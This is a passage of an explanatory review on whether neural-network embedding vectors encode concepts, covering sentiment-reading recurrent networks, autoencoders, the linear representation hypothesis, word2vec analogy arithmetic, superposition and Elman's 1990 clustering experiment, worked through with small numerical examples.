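# Do embedding vectors encode concepts? The evidence from recurrent networks, autoencoders and language models

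## What it means for a vector to encode a concept

An embedding vector is the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input such as a word, a photograph or a sentence. A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another. The network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. A list of d numbers is also a point in a space of d dimensions, where d is commonly in the hundreds or thousands, so every input has a position in the embedding space of each layer.

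Many researchers hold that concepts such as "bird", "past tense" or "positive opinion" each correspond to an identifiable direction or region in an embedding space. The idea has roots in the 1980s, and much current work on language models assumes it. It is disputed, partly because the evidence is mixed and partly because different people mean different things by it.

A concept is a category or property that people use to sort and reason about things. A feature is a property of the input that an embedding vector records, whether or not people have a word for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of research on the inner workings of networks, uses both words differently. In the survey, a concept may lack any human description, and a feature is a structure inside the network that must affect what the network does.

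### A network that reads a review

Take a network that reads a restaurant review and has to decide whether the reviewer liked the place. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained several of these on reviews from Yelp and on two collections of film reviews. They used recurrent networks, which take in a text one word at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each word to the next. The whole mechanism fits in one line:

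hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the vector for the t-th word, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state before that word, and f is the same function at every step. In the simplest recurrent networks, f multiplies the old state by one table of weights and the word vector by another, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. More complex networks, such as the LSTM and the GRU, add gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. Because f is fixed, the final hidden state has the same length for a ten-word review as for a five-hundred-word one. The readout, a weighted sum of that state's entries, gives the verdict.

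Maheswaranathan and colleagues observed that words such as "amazing" and "great" moved the hidden state in one direction, "bad" and "horrible" moved it in the opposite direction, and neutral words hardly moved it. The hidden state at the end of a review is a list of numbers. Does that list encode the concept "positive opinion"?

Suppose a readout judges each review from its vector alone. If its judgments are accurate, the vector must contain the information needed to make them, but so do the text of the review and a photograph of the page. Saying that the vector *encodes* the concept also implies that the concept can be found in the same place in the vector space from one review to the next, and usually that the network's later computation depends on that place.

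The review classifier is a somewhat unfair test, because its training labels were already opinions. The claim is more interesting when the training doesn't supply the concept. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017) trained a recurrent network only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found that a threshold on one of its 4,096 units separated positive from negative film reviews.

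Autoencoders also do without labels. An autoencoder consists of two networks joined end to end. The encoder E turns an input x into a code z = E(x), whose entries researchers call latents, and the decoder D turns the code back into an attempted copy D(z). Training adjusts both to make the reconstruction loss small:

loss = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

The loss is the squared difference between original and copy, summed over all entries. If x is (0.3, 0, 0.3) and the copy comes out as (0.25, 0.05, 0.3), the loss is 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0 = 0.005. An autoencoder with a code as wide as its input could simply copy the input, so the designer has to constrain the code. The usual constraint is to give the code fewer entries than the input. A sparse autoencoder instead has a very wide code, but only a few entries may be active at once. With either constraint, the code is an embedding vector, and we can ask the same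 questions about it as about the hidden state.

### Patterns instead of single units

The obvious way to represent a concept in a network is to give it its own unit. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation and argued for an alternative, in which each concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units and each unit is part of the patterns for many concepts.

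In their main example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If each animal has its own unit, learning changes the connections of the chimpanzee unit, and the network's expectations about gorillas stay the same unless the designer adds some further process. With distributed patterns, learning changes the connections from all the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network's expectations about gorillas change too. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections undo the change on the units that all apes share but leave it on the units that distinguish chimpanzees. This requires the patterns for the various apes to be partly identical and partly different.

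The part shared by every ape's list of numbers is already close to a modern concept vector. Hinton and colleagues also acknowledged that overlapping patterns interfere with one another when the facts are unrelated. Making the patterns perpendicular stops the interference but also removes the useful generalisation.

### Direction, half-space, region

A made-up hidden state with three entries can show the main ways a vector can encode a concept. Suppose reading five reviews produces the hidden states below. Take the direction w = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), which has length 1. To project a state h onto w, we multiply their matching entries and add the products. For the rave review, w·h = (2/3)(0.3) − (1/3)(0) + (2/3)(0.3) = 0.4.

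| Review | Final state h | Projection w·h | Above 0.05? | Distance from (0.2, 0, 0.2) | Within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rave | (0.3, 0, 0.3) | 0.4 | yes | 0.14 | yes |
| Mild praise | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | yes | 0.17 | yes |
| Plain description | (0.3, 0.6, 0) | 0 | no | 0.64 | no |
| Complaint | (−0.2, 0.1, −0.2) | −0.3 | no | 0.57 | no |
| Delirious rave | (0.6, 0, 0.6) | 0.8 | yes | 0.57 | no |

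When a *direction* encodes "positive opinion", the concept is a matter of degree, and projecting the reviews onto that direction orders them from −0.3 to 0.8. The projection uses all three entries of each vector. Reading only one entry can be misleading, because the first is 0.3 for both the rave and the plain description.

With a threshold, the concept becomes a *half-space*, where every point on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to w counts as positive, however far out it lies. A concept can also be a *region* around a typical case. If the typical positive review is (0.2, 0, 0.2) and the permitted distance is 0.2, the delirious rave falls outside the region because it is too extreme. No direction with a threshold can reproduce this region. The points (0, 0, 0), (0.2, 0, 0.2) and (0.6, 0, 0.6) lie on one line and only the middle one is in the region, but no flat boundary can separate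 the middle point from both outer points. A researcher who looks only for directions will therefore miss concepts of this kind.

The one-entry autoencoder works like the direction case. Suppose the encoder computes z = w·x and the decoder returns z times w. The encoder gives the rave a code of 0.4, and the decoder turns that into a copy of about (0.27, −0.13, 0.27), with a loss of 0.02. The plain description gets a code of 0, so its copy is all zeros and keeps no information about it. Training would choose the direction with the lowest average loss over the data, which may not be one that people have a word for.

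We can also write along a direction by adding a multiple of it to a vector. Adding 0.6w to the complaint's vector gives (0.2, −0.1, 0.2), which has a positive projection of 0.3 on w. This doesn't prove anything yet, because adding a multiple of any unit-length vector to h, even a random one, raises the projection on that vector by that multiple. We still need to check whether the network's verdict changes too.

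The direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction in which the network stores it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, a 2026 paper on storage capacity, illustrates this with "cat" and "happy". Suppose a network with two dimensions adds (1, 0) for a cat and (0.6, 0.8) for happiness. Projecting a happy non-cat onto the cat vector then gives 0.6, when it should give 0. Taking the dot product with (1, −0.75) instead gives 1 for the cat and 0 for happiness, so the cat feature can be read exactly even though the stored directions are far from perpendicular.

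### Convex regions

Peter Gärdenfors of Lund University developed a version of the region picture in cognitive science, the theory of conceptual spaces. It places objects in a space where distance measures how different they seem to people. The standard example is colour. *What Are Natural Concepts?*, by Douven and Gärdenfors, describes it as a space with three dimensions (brightness, hue and saturation) in which "red" is a region. Gärdenfors also proposes that such regions are convex, which *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) explains as meaning that any point between two instances of a concept is also an instance.

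The proposal covers both a ball around a typical case and a half-space, because both are convex. In *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, a reply to the critic José Hernández-Conde, Gärdenfors notes that "long" and "heavy" have no typical case but still pick out convex regions. He also insists that convexity is a prediction that could fail, not a requirement. It does fail for some ordinary concepts in some spaces. In the toy example, "strong opinion" covers projections above 0.25 or below −0.25. The rave and the complaint both qualify, but the point halfway between them, (0.05, 0.05, 0.05), is a lukewarm review with a projection of 0.05, so it does not.

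Gärdenfors's spaces reflect human similarity judgements, while a network learns its space in training, so convexity in one does not imply convexity in the other. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested for this in networks for images, audio, human activity, text and medical images, and found approximate convexity in all five domains. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) builds on Gärdenfors's theory for a vision network, treating convex tiles as concepts and extreme points as typical cases.

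Convexity has a technical advantage over distance because it does not depend on how each entry of the hidden state is scaled. Suppose someone multiplies the second entry of every hidden state by ten and divides the matching readout weight by ten. The verdicts stay the same, half-spaces remain half-spaces and convex regions remain convex, but three of the five distances in the table change and the ball becomes elongated. Claims about which reviews lie near each other, or which directions are perpendicular, therefore depend on a choice of scale that the network's behaviour does not determine.

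Convexity alone is also far from enough to make a region a concept. A space of a thousand dimensions contains infinitely many convex regions, such as balls and half-spaces, and most of them match nothing anyone would want to name. Douven and Gärdenfors concede that convexity is not enough for human concepts either. What else a vector would need to encode a concept is a separate philosophical question.

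### The linear representation hypothesis

The best-known general claim in the field is the linear representation hypothesis. In the wording that Elhage and colleagues popularized in 2022, it holds that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in the embedding space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

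In the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind distinguishes two forms of the claim that features are directions: the strong form, that *all* features a network uses are directions, and the weak form, that *some* are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, and warns that many successful examples do little to support the strong form. That seems right, because researchers have mostly looked for directions, using tools that find directions.

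The strong form has a large payoff if it holds. As Barez and colleagues write it, an embedding vector would then be approximately a sum,

h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a fixed feature direction and each α says how strongly that feature is present in input x. A complete list of the φ's would amount to a complete inventory of what the layer holds. Barez and colleagues themselves judge the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings and no universal law.

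Researchers disagree about what it means for a direction to encode a concept. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds no consensus on how to formulate the linear representation hypothesis and distinguishes two versions. In the first, each feature has its own line in the space. In the second, the representation is linear in the mathematical sense, so two features together give the sum of their vectors, and a feature twice as strong gives a vector twice as long. A representation can fit the first version but not the second. For example, if a line in the space holds a map coordinate, doubling the value gives a different place, not more of the same feature. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also states that the hypothesis "is not a single claim".

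One solid counterexample would refute the strong form, that all features are directions, and there are candidates, among them recurrent networks that store a word's position in a non-linear way. Perhaps for this reason, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states the strong form as "all or the vast majority", which a single counterexample would not refute. The weak form, that some features are directions, is even harder to refute, because it allows for any number of features that are not. Strictly speaking, a single good example proves it, which leaves little to investigate.

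### A version that could turn out false

Lee and colleagues propose replacing general talk about features with testable claims. Each claim must specify a network M, a location l inside it, one feature f, a distribution D of inputs, a way to score errors and the amount of error ε to tolerate. Supporting such a claim then requires establishing two separate things.

*Formation* is about how the network turns the input into the vector. The network has formed a linear representation of f if there is a weight matrix W and a constant b such that W·emb(x) + b approximates the correct value of f with an average error of at most ε over D.

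*Use* concerns how the vector affects the output. If a vector represents a feature, a researcher can alter the vector in a way that should correspond to a change in the feature. The network uses the representation if its output then changes in the corresponding way.

For the review reader, M could be one particular trained network, l the hidden state after the last word, f "the reviewer gave four stars or more", D a set of Yelp reviews not used in training, and ε a 10% error rate. The formation claim is false if no weighted sum of the hidden state's components, combined with a threshold, classifies at least 90% of the reviews correctly. The use claim is false if moving the hidden state across that threshold does not change the network's verdicts.

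For this definition to be useful, ε must be well below the error rate of always guessing the most common label. If 90% of the reviews in D are positive, a rule with W = 0 that always answers "positive" meets the 10% tolerance without using the vector. The rule must also be tested on data that wasn't used to fit it, because in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can separate 4,097 vectors according to almost any labels, even random ones.

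The question "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" has no single answer, because the answer depends on the definition of the feature, the data, the location in the network and the network itself. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers predicted from its vectors whether a square held a black or a white stone with only 62–75% accuracy. When they instead predicted whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. Only the definition of the feature had changed. Changing the data can matter as much. One well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on one collection of analogy puzzles and under 30% on a larger one. The mathematical arguments for linear structure mostly concern the last layer of a language model, while experiments tend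 to find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained the mismatch. Networks also keep changing, so a result for one model is at best a good guess about its successor.

Formation and use also call for different kinds of evidence. Distances and differences between vectors, and small classifiers trained to read a property off them (probes), bear on formation. They can show that a feature is available in the vectors, but not that the network uses it, because a later layer may ignore it. A failed linear probe is weak evidence that the feature is absent, since recovering it may require a curved boundary. Evidence about use comes from interventions, in which a researcher alters the vector while the network runs and observes the output. Autoencoders propose candidate features without anyone naming them in advance, and each candidate must then be tested for both formation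 and use. Studies of circles, spirals and bounded regions test whether a direction is the right shape to look for. Comparisons with human judgements, and between separately trained networks, help show whether a feature is specific to one model.

Much of the literature does none of this testing. Lee and colleagues sorted papers by how they use the hypothesis and found that a large share assume it to justify a linear method, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder. The observations in those papers still stand, but if a study never tried a non-linear alternative, its success with a linear tool is little evidence that the network's own representation is linear.

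## Theoretical reasons to expect concept directions

There are three theoretical reasons to expect concept directions. The first comes from how often words occur near each other, and the second from how a language model computes the probability of the next word. The third comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and mostly answers the objection that a few thousand dimensions are too few to represent all the concepts in a language.

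### From word counts to analogies

Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, learns a vector for each word from raw text. In a well-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result whose nearest word, excluding those three, is often "queen". The training uses no labels for gender or royalty. Word2vec pairs each word w in the text with each neighbouring word c, and represents w by a word vector **w** and c by a context vector **c**. Training raises the dot product **w**·**c** for pairs that occur in the text and lowers it for k random pairs per real pair.

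Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process settles. Suppose w and c occur together n times, while chance alone would predict r times. Write x for their dot product and σ(x) for 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Each real pair pushes x up by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(x), and each random pair pushes it down in proportion to σ(x). The pushes balance when

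n · (1 − σ(x)) = k · r · σ(x)

Since σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) equals eˣ, this gives

**w**·**c** = log(n/r) − log k

The term log(n/r) is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. Suppose that out of a million pairs, "king" is in 1,000 and "throne" is in 2,000. By chance, they would occur together in 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 pairs. If they occur together in 32, the ratio is 16 and the PMI is log₂ 16 = 4.

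The formula is exact only if every dot product can vary independently of the others, which requires far more dimensions than anyone uses. For a Wikipedia vocabulary of 189,533 words and k = 1, Levy and Goldberg found that word2vec's training objective was 31% away from its best possible value with 100 dimensions and 7% away with 1,000. When dimensions are limited, training fits frequent pairs better because errors on them affect the objective more.

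Now the analogy. The invented PMI values below are in base 2, so each extra point doubles the ratio to chance.

| Context word | king | man | woman | king − man + woman | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| throne | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| beard | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| gown | 0 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| hive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the first three rows the arithmetic gives exactly the value for "queen", because being royal adds the same amount for a man as for a woman. "Hive" breaks the pattern, since bees have queens and no kings. Written with probabilities, the condition for a context word c is

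P(c | king) / P(c | queen) = P(c | man) / P(c | woman)

If this holds for every context word, the vector king − man + woman − queen has a dot product of zero with every context vector (the log k terms cancel). If the context vectors point in enough different directions to span the space, only the zero vector satisfies this, so king − man + woman equals queen. In practice, king − man + woman only has to be closer to "queen" than to any other word, so the analogy still works if a few context words, such as "hive", don't fit the pattern. *Analogies Explained* (2019) gives a full proof of this kind, with explicit error terms.

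Why should the ratios match at all? Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive the match from a simple model of vocabulary. Each word is a list of yes/no attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, written as +1 or −1. Each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the rest, so the effects multiply, and the logarithm in the PMI turns the product into a sum. If both values of each attribute are equally common, the PMI of words a and b is, apart from a constant,

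γ₁a₁b₁ + γ₂a₂b₂ + γ₃a₃b₃ + …

where γ measures how strongly an attribute affects the company a word keeps. That sum is a dot product. A vector with entries √γ₁·a₁, √γ₂·a₂ and so on reproduces it, so every attribute gets its own direction and the analogies are exact.

The model also explains why analogies still work after researchers delete every co-occurrence of the paired words, such as king with queen and man with woman. With eight attributes, the model has 256 words and a co-occurrence table of 65,536 entries. Deleting all pairs that differ only in gender removes 256 entries, or 0.4%. The vector for "king" barely changes because it depends on the word's relations to the whole vocabulary. Korchinski and colleagues removed the corresponding pairs from Wikipedia counts and found only a small loss of accuracy.

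Real words are more complicated than this. "Bank" has several meanings, attributes depend on one another, and accuracy varies widely between kinds of analogy.

### Circles and trees from the same counts

Some concepts, such as the month, have more than two values. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mainly on the gap between them. April and June are about as closely associated as September and November. The dot product of two months' word vectors should therefore also depend mainly on the gap. Placing month m at an angle of 30m degrees on a circle of radius 1 achieves this, because the dot product of two points on that circle is the cosine of the angle between them. They prove that word-embedding models trained on such counts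 learn a circle, plus smaller, higher-frequency waves in further dimensions. Years do not wrap around, so they lie on an open, rippled curve. Places whose association depends on the distance between them form a curved map.

The circle of months is as robust as the analogies. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from Wikipedia counts covering 25,000 words, and the months' 1,000-dimensional vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Words like "ski" and "beach" carry enough information about the seasons to reconstruct the circle.

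The theory of word counts predicts a direction for each yes/no attribute and a curve for a quantity like time. If it explains the relation between king and queen, that is a reason to doubt the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Karkada and colleagues also prove that a weighted sum of a vector's entries can recover a year or a latitude from these curves, with an error that shrinks as more of the waves are included. Linear tools therefore may not distinguish a curve from a direction.

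Co-occurrence counts also produce directions for nested categories. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree of kinds, where a bird is an animal and an animal is an organism. The association between two words in text falls roughly exponentially with their distance in the tree. From this they proved that, after a first direction that reflects only a word's level in the tree, the direction with the most variation separates the broadest branches, such as plants from animals, and further directions separate finer ones, such as birds from fish. They found this ordering in word2vec-style vectors and, less exactly, in the output vectors of the language model Gemma 2B.

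Park and colleagues found earlier that in language models the step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from "animal" to "bird", is nearly perpendicular to the vector for the general concept. They had derived this by reasoning that, in a useful representation, changing a bird into a fish shouldn't affect whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart got the same near-perpendicularity from vectors built only from a formula for how association falls off with distance. They conclude that the organization "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". That goes beyond their evidence, since their proofs cover word2vec and not language models. But near-perpendicularity can no longer serve as proof of a special mechanism for hierarchies.

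### Frequent and rare pairs

If word counts produce linear structure, the structure should be clearer for words that often occur together. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested this on about two dozen kinds of facts, such as countries and their capitals, in three language models with public training data. For each kind, they fitted one linear map (a table of weights plus a constant) to turn the middle-layer vector of the subject ("France") into the final-layer vector from which the model produces the answer ("Paris"). They then used the map to edit the subject's vector and counted how often the model switched to a different subject's answer.

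The success rate of these edits rose with the average number of times subject and answer occurred together in the training data (r = 0.82). Success correlated less strongly with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Average success passed 90% at roughly 1,000 joint occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues could follow the two OLMo models through training, and found that it didn't matter how early the pairs reached the threshold.

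A star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing a few examples, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. A model can evidently retrieve facts without relying on a single linear map.

This is a correlation, and nobody retrained a model with the rare pairs made common. Models also answer questions about frequent facts more accurately, and the two effects are hard to separate. A linear map is also more general than a concept direction, because the step from king to queen adds one fixed vector, whereas W can also rotate and stretch the input vector.

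### The output layer

The second argument doesn't depend on word counts. A language model's last step turns the final embedding vector h into a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Each word y has an output vector u(y), and its score is the dot product h·u(y). A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so that they add up to 1:

p(y) = exp(h·u(y)) / (sum of exp(h·u(v)) over all words v)

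If we divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the total cancels:

log [p(queen) / p(king)] = h·(u(queen) − u(king))

The preference for one word over another is thus a projection of h onto a fixed direction. This is true of any network with this last step, including recurrent networks that predict the next word, even before training. But it only gives a direction for each *pair of words*. For gender to have a direction, the vector difference between "queen" and "king" must be parallel to the one between "woman" and "man".

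Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give two reasons why training should make the differences between female and male word vectors parallel. The simpler one concerns texts that leave gender open, such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a". Suppose that in each such text, the odds of the female word against the male word are the same for every pair. Then the text's vector h has the same dot product with every pair's difference, so the differences can vary only in directions perpendicular to all of these texts' vectors. Real text rarely meets this condition, as Jiang and colleagues admit.

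Their other theorem concerns texts that determine the gender of the next word. After a text that requires a female word, the probability of "king" should be close to zero, so h·(u(queen) − u(king)) should be very large. It should be very negative after a text that requires a male word. No finite vector makes a probability exactly zero, so gradient descent, the usual training procedure, keeps lengthening u(queen) − u(king), and the vector's direction approaches the one that separates the two kinds of text by the widest margin. The same texts determine that direction for woman and man, so the two difference vectors end up parallel.

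The proof covers only a simplified part of training and holds the vectors of the texts fixed. It also treats each concept as either present or absent, so it does not explain the circular arrangement of months. However, Jiang and colleagues still found linear structure in simulations with randomly generated dependencies between concepts, which suggests that linear structure does not require equal odds. They also confirmed some of the theory's predictions in the language model LLaMA-2. Autoencoders have no such output layer, and an impossibility theorem limits what similar arguments could guarantee for them.

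### The causal inner product

"Linear" can mean that differences between paired words share a direction, that the concept can be read from h with a weighted sum, or that adding a vector to h changes the concept in the output. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) showed how to connect all three senses in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, but they first had to address the problem that training doesn't determine the angles between vectors.

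For example, in two dimensions, let (1, 0) be the difference between the output vectors of female and male words, and (0, 1) the difference between those of French and English words. These differences are perpendicular. Now replace every output vector (a, b) by (a + b, b) and every final embedding vector (p, q) by (p, q − p). The dot product of any embedding vector with any output vector stays the same, because p(a + b) + (q − p)b = pa + qb, so the model's predictions stay the same too. But the two differences are now (1, 0) and (1, 1), at an angle of 45 degrees.

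The *causal inner product* is a replacement for the ordinary dot product that makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary freely of each other, as a word's gender and its language can. In practice, researchers estimate it from the spread of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. If Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how the entries vary together, the inner product of u and v is

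⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

This number is the same before and after the replacement in the example, because Σ changes along with the vectors.

Differences between word pairs connect the three senses of "linear". Let u be the difference between the output vectors of female and male words, and v the difference between those of French and English words. Adding Σ⁻¹u to h raises the log-odds of female over male words by uᵀΣ⁻¹u, which is always positive. It changes the log-odds of French over English words by vᵀΣ⁻¹u, which is zero if the two concepts are perpendicular in the new sense. So word-pair differences give both the vector for reading a concept, u, and the vector for changing it without affecting concepts perpendicular to it, Σ⁻¹u.

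In LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues found directions for gender, for translation from English to French and for several grammatical changes. Lee and colleagues note that Park's team did not find one for the relation between a part and its whole. The directions for separable concepts were nearly perpendicular, but so are random vectors in a space this large. *The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), a dissertation from the University of Chicago, extends the framework to categories with more than two members and to hierarchies.

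### Room for many directions

A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language surely has more than a few thousand concepts. More concepts can fit if their directions only need to be nearly perpendicular. Two random vectors whose entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d have length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. This dot product is the sum of d terms of size 1/d with random signs. Most of the terms cancel, typically leaving around 1/√d. For d = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 89 degrees.

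Large overlaps are very rare. The probability that the cosine of a given pair exceeds ε in either direction is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). Among N vectors there are about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of bad pairs stays below one as long as N is less than about

exp(dε²/4)

For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, this is about 28,000 vectors, nearly seven times the number of dimensions. For ε = 0.2, it exceeds 10¹⁷. The formula gives only the number that random choice guarantees, and it is useless for small ε. At ε = 0.05 it gives 13 vectors, although 4,096 perpendicular ones are available. Some overlap is still unavoidable. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) cites a classical bound that the largest overlap among many more than d vectors is at least about 1/√d, however they are arranged.

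### Superposition

*Superposition* is the storage of more features than there are dimensions by means of overlapping directions. Much of the current thinking about it goes back to toy models that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. These are tiny autoencoders. The input x lists the values of n features, most of them zero at any one time. A table of weights W compresses x into d numbers, with d smaller than n, and the reconstruction is

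x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and b is a list of constants.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the idea with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue get directions 120 degrees apart, so any two have a dot product of −1/2. If only red is present, at strength 1, the readouts WᵀWx are 1 for red and −1/2 for the other two. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so with b = 0 the recovery is perfect. If red and green are both present at strength 1, their readouts are 1/2 each and blue's is −1, so the network detects the right colours at half strength. If all three are present at equal strength (white), the vectors cancel, and the network gives the same output as when none are present (black).

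The scheme therefore works when features are *sparse*, meaning few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues found that networks trained on sparse features learned to store more features than they had dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the ReLU's importance with the smallest case, two features stored in one dimension as opposite signs. As both features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of their variation, while no purely linear readout recovers more than half.

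Overlaps between directions, or interference, limit how many features can be present at once and still be read out reliably. In the earlier example of 28,000 directions with overlaps of at most 0.1, let each feature be either absent (0) or present (1). With five present, a present feature reads at least 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6 and an absent one at most 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 always separates them. With six present, a present feature could read as low as 0.5 and an absent one as high as 0.6, so no threshold is guaranteed to work.

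Allowing k features at once thus means keeping the overlaps ε below about 1/k. The number of available directions depends on dε², so the required width d grows with k². *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that this is close to the best possible for linear readout. A width on the order of k² log m is enough to store m features with k present at once, but a much smaller width is not. Non-linear recovery methods need only about k log(m/k) dimensions. In both cases, the total number of features can grow exponentially with d, so the main limit is on how many are present at once.

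These are worst cases, and interference from random combinations of features partly cancels. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that with suitable directions, a ReLU readout identifies every combination of up to about √d features and almost every random combination of up to about d/log n. For d = 4,096 and n = 28,000, these limits are 64 and 400, ignoring constant factors.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that interference can help with real text, although most of this work treats it as noise. In its experiment, the same kind of autoencoder learned to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, so a network that gives them overlapping directions can use each as evidence for the other. Under strong compression, or with a penalty on large weights, related words formed clusters. The months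 again formed a circle. We should therefore not expect related concepts to have nearly perpendicular directions.

Superposition is weaker evidence for the linear representation hypothesis than its popularity suggests. The toy models show that a network could store a great many features as directions, but they can't show that networks do, because the toy encoder is a single weight matrix, which gives every feature a direction by construction.

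### Last-layer theorems, middle-layer findings

The theorems of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues apply only to the final vector h, where word probabilities are computed directly from dot products. A middle-layer vector still passes through several non-linear layers, so the log-odds need not be a weighted sum of its entries. Yet experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues report that reading and steering sentiment work best there and get worse towards the final layers, while linear readouts of dates and places stop improving about halfway through the model.

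The theory of word counts doesn't close this gap because it covers models with one fixed vector per word, whereas a middle-layer vector also depends on the surrounding text. Karkada and colleagues observed that the circle of months in a language model became rounder from layer to layer when the text made clear that "May" was the month, but they have no theory of this yet.

Elhage and colleagues gave an argument that does apply to the middle layers. A typical layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so it can read a feature stored along a direction in a single step. A simple recurrent network does the same with its previous hidden state at every word. This makes directions a convenient way to store features, but it doesn't prove that training will produce them. A network with several layers left to run, or many words left to process, can store a feature in some other form and convert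 it later.

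## Similarity and analogy tests on word vectors

Researchers looked for concepts in the positions of word vectors long before there was a theory of concept directions. They produced the vectors by training a network or counting words, then measured distances and differences between them without further training.

### Elman's cluster tree

In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Jeffrey Elman trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next word of a text. A program generated the text from 29 nouns and verbs, making 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate" and "cat move", and running them together without breaks. The network received each word as a list of 31 digits, with a 1 in that word's own position and 0s everywhere else. Any two of these lists are equally far apart, so they made "cat" no more similar to "mouse" than to "smash".

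The program chose words partly at random, so the network could not predict the next word with certainty. After six passes through the text, its outputs closely matched the true frequencies of the possible next words, with an average cosine of 0.92. Elman then froze the weights, ran the text through once more and saved the 150-entry hidden state at each of the 27,354 words. He averaged the states for each distinct word and applied hierarchical clustering, which joins the closest vectors into groups, then the closest groups into larger ones, until all the vectors form a single tree.

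The two main branches were verbs and nouns. The verbs split according to whether they always, sometimes or never take an object. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, the animate ones into humans and animals, and the inanimate ones into groups such as food and breakable things. Lions, dragons and monsters formed their own branch. These were largely the classes the program used to generate the sentences, and the network recovered them from word order alone.

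Tony Plate pointed out that words of the same category could have similar average hidden states even in a network that had learned nothing. A hidden state depends on the preceding words as well as the current one, and words of the same category tend to follow the same words. Elman responded by clustering all the individual states, and reported the same tree, with no state on another word's branch. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would have tested Plate's objection more directly.

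Elman also replaced "man" throughout a new text with "zog", a word the network had never seen, and did no further training. "Zog" took the position of "man" in the tree. Since the network had learned nothing about "zog", that position must come from the words before it. The hidden state evidently records what kind of word fits the context, but this is also the effect that Plate warned about.

The individual states for "boy" at the start of a sentence mostly clustered apart from those at the end, and so did the states for "girl". Elman suggested that the states for two occurrences of "John" are related in space in the same way as the states for the matching occurrences of "Mary". Analogy tests rest on a similar idea, that the same change of meaning or role corresponds to the same step in the space.

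### The vector-offset method

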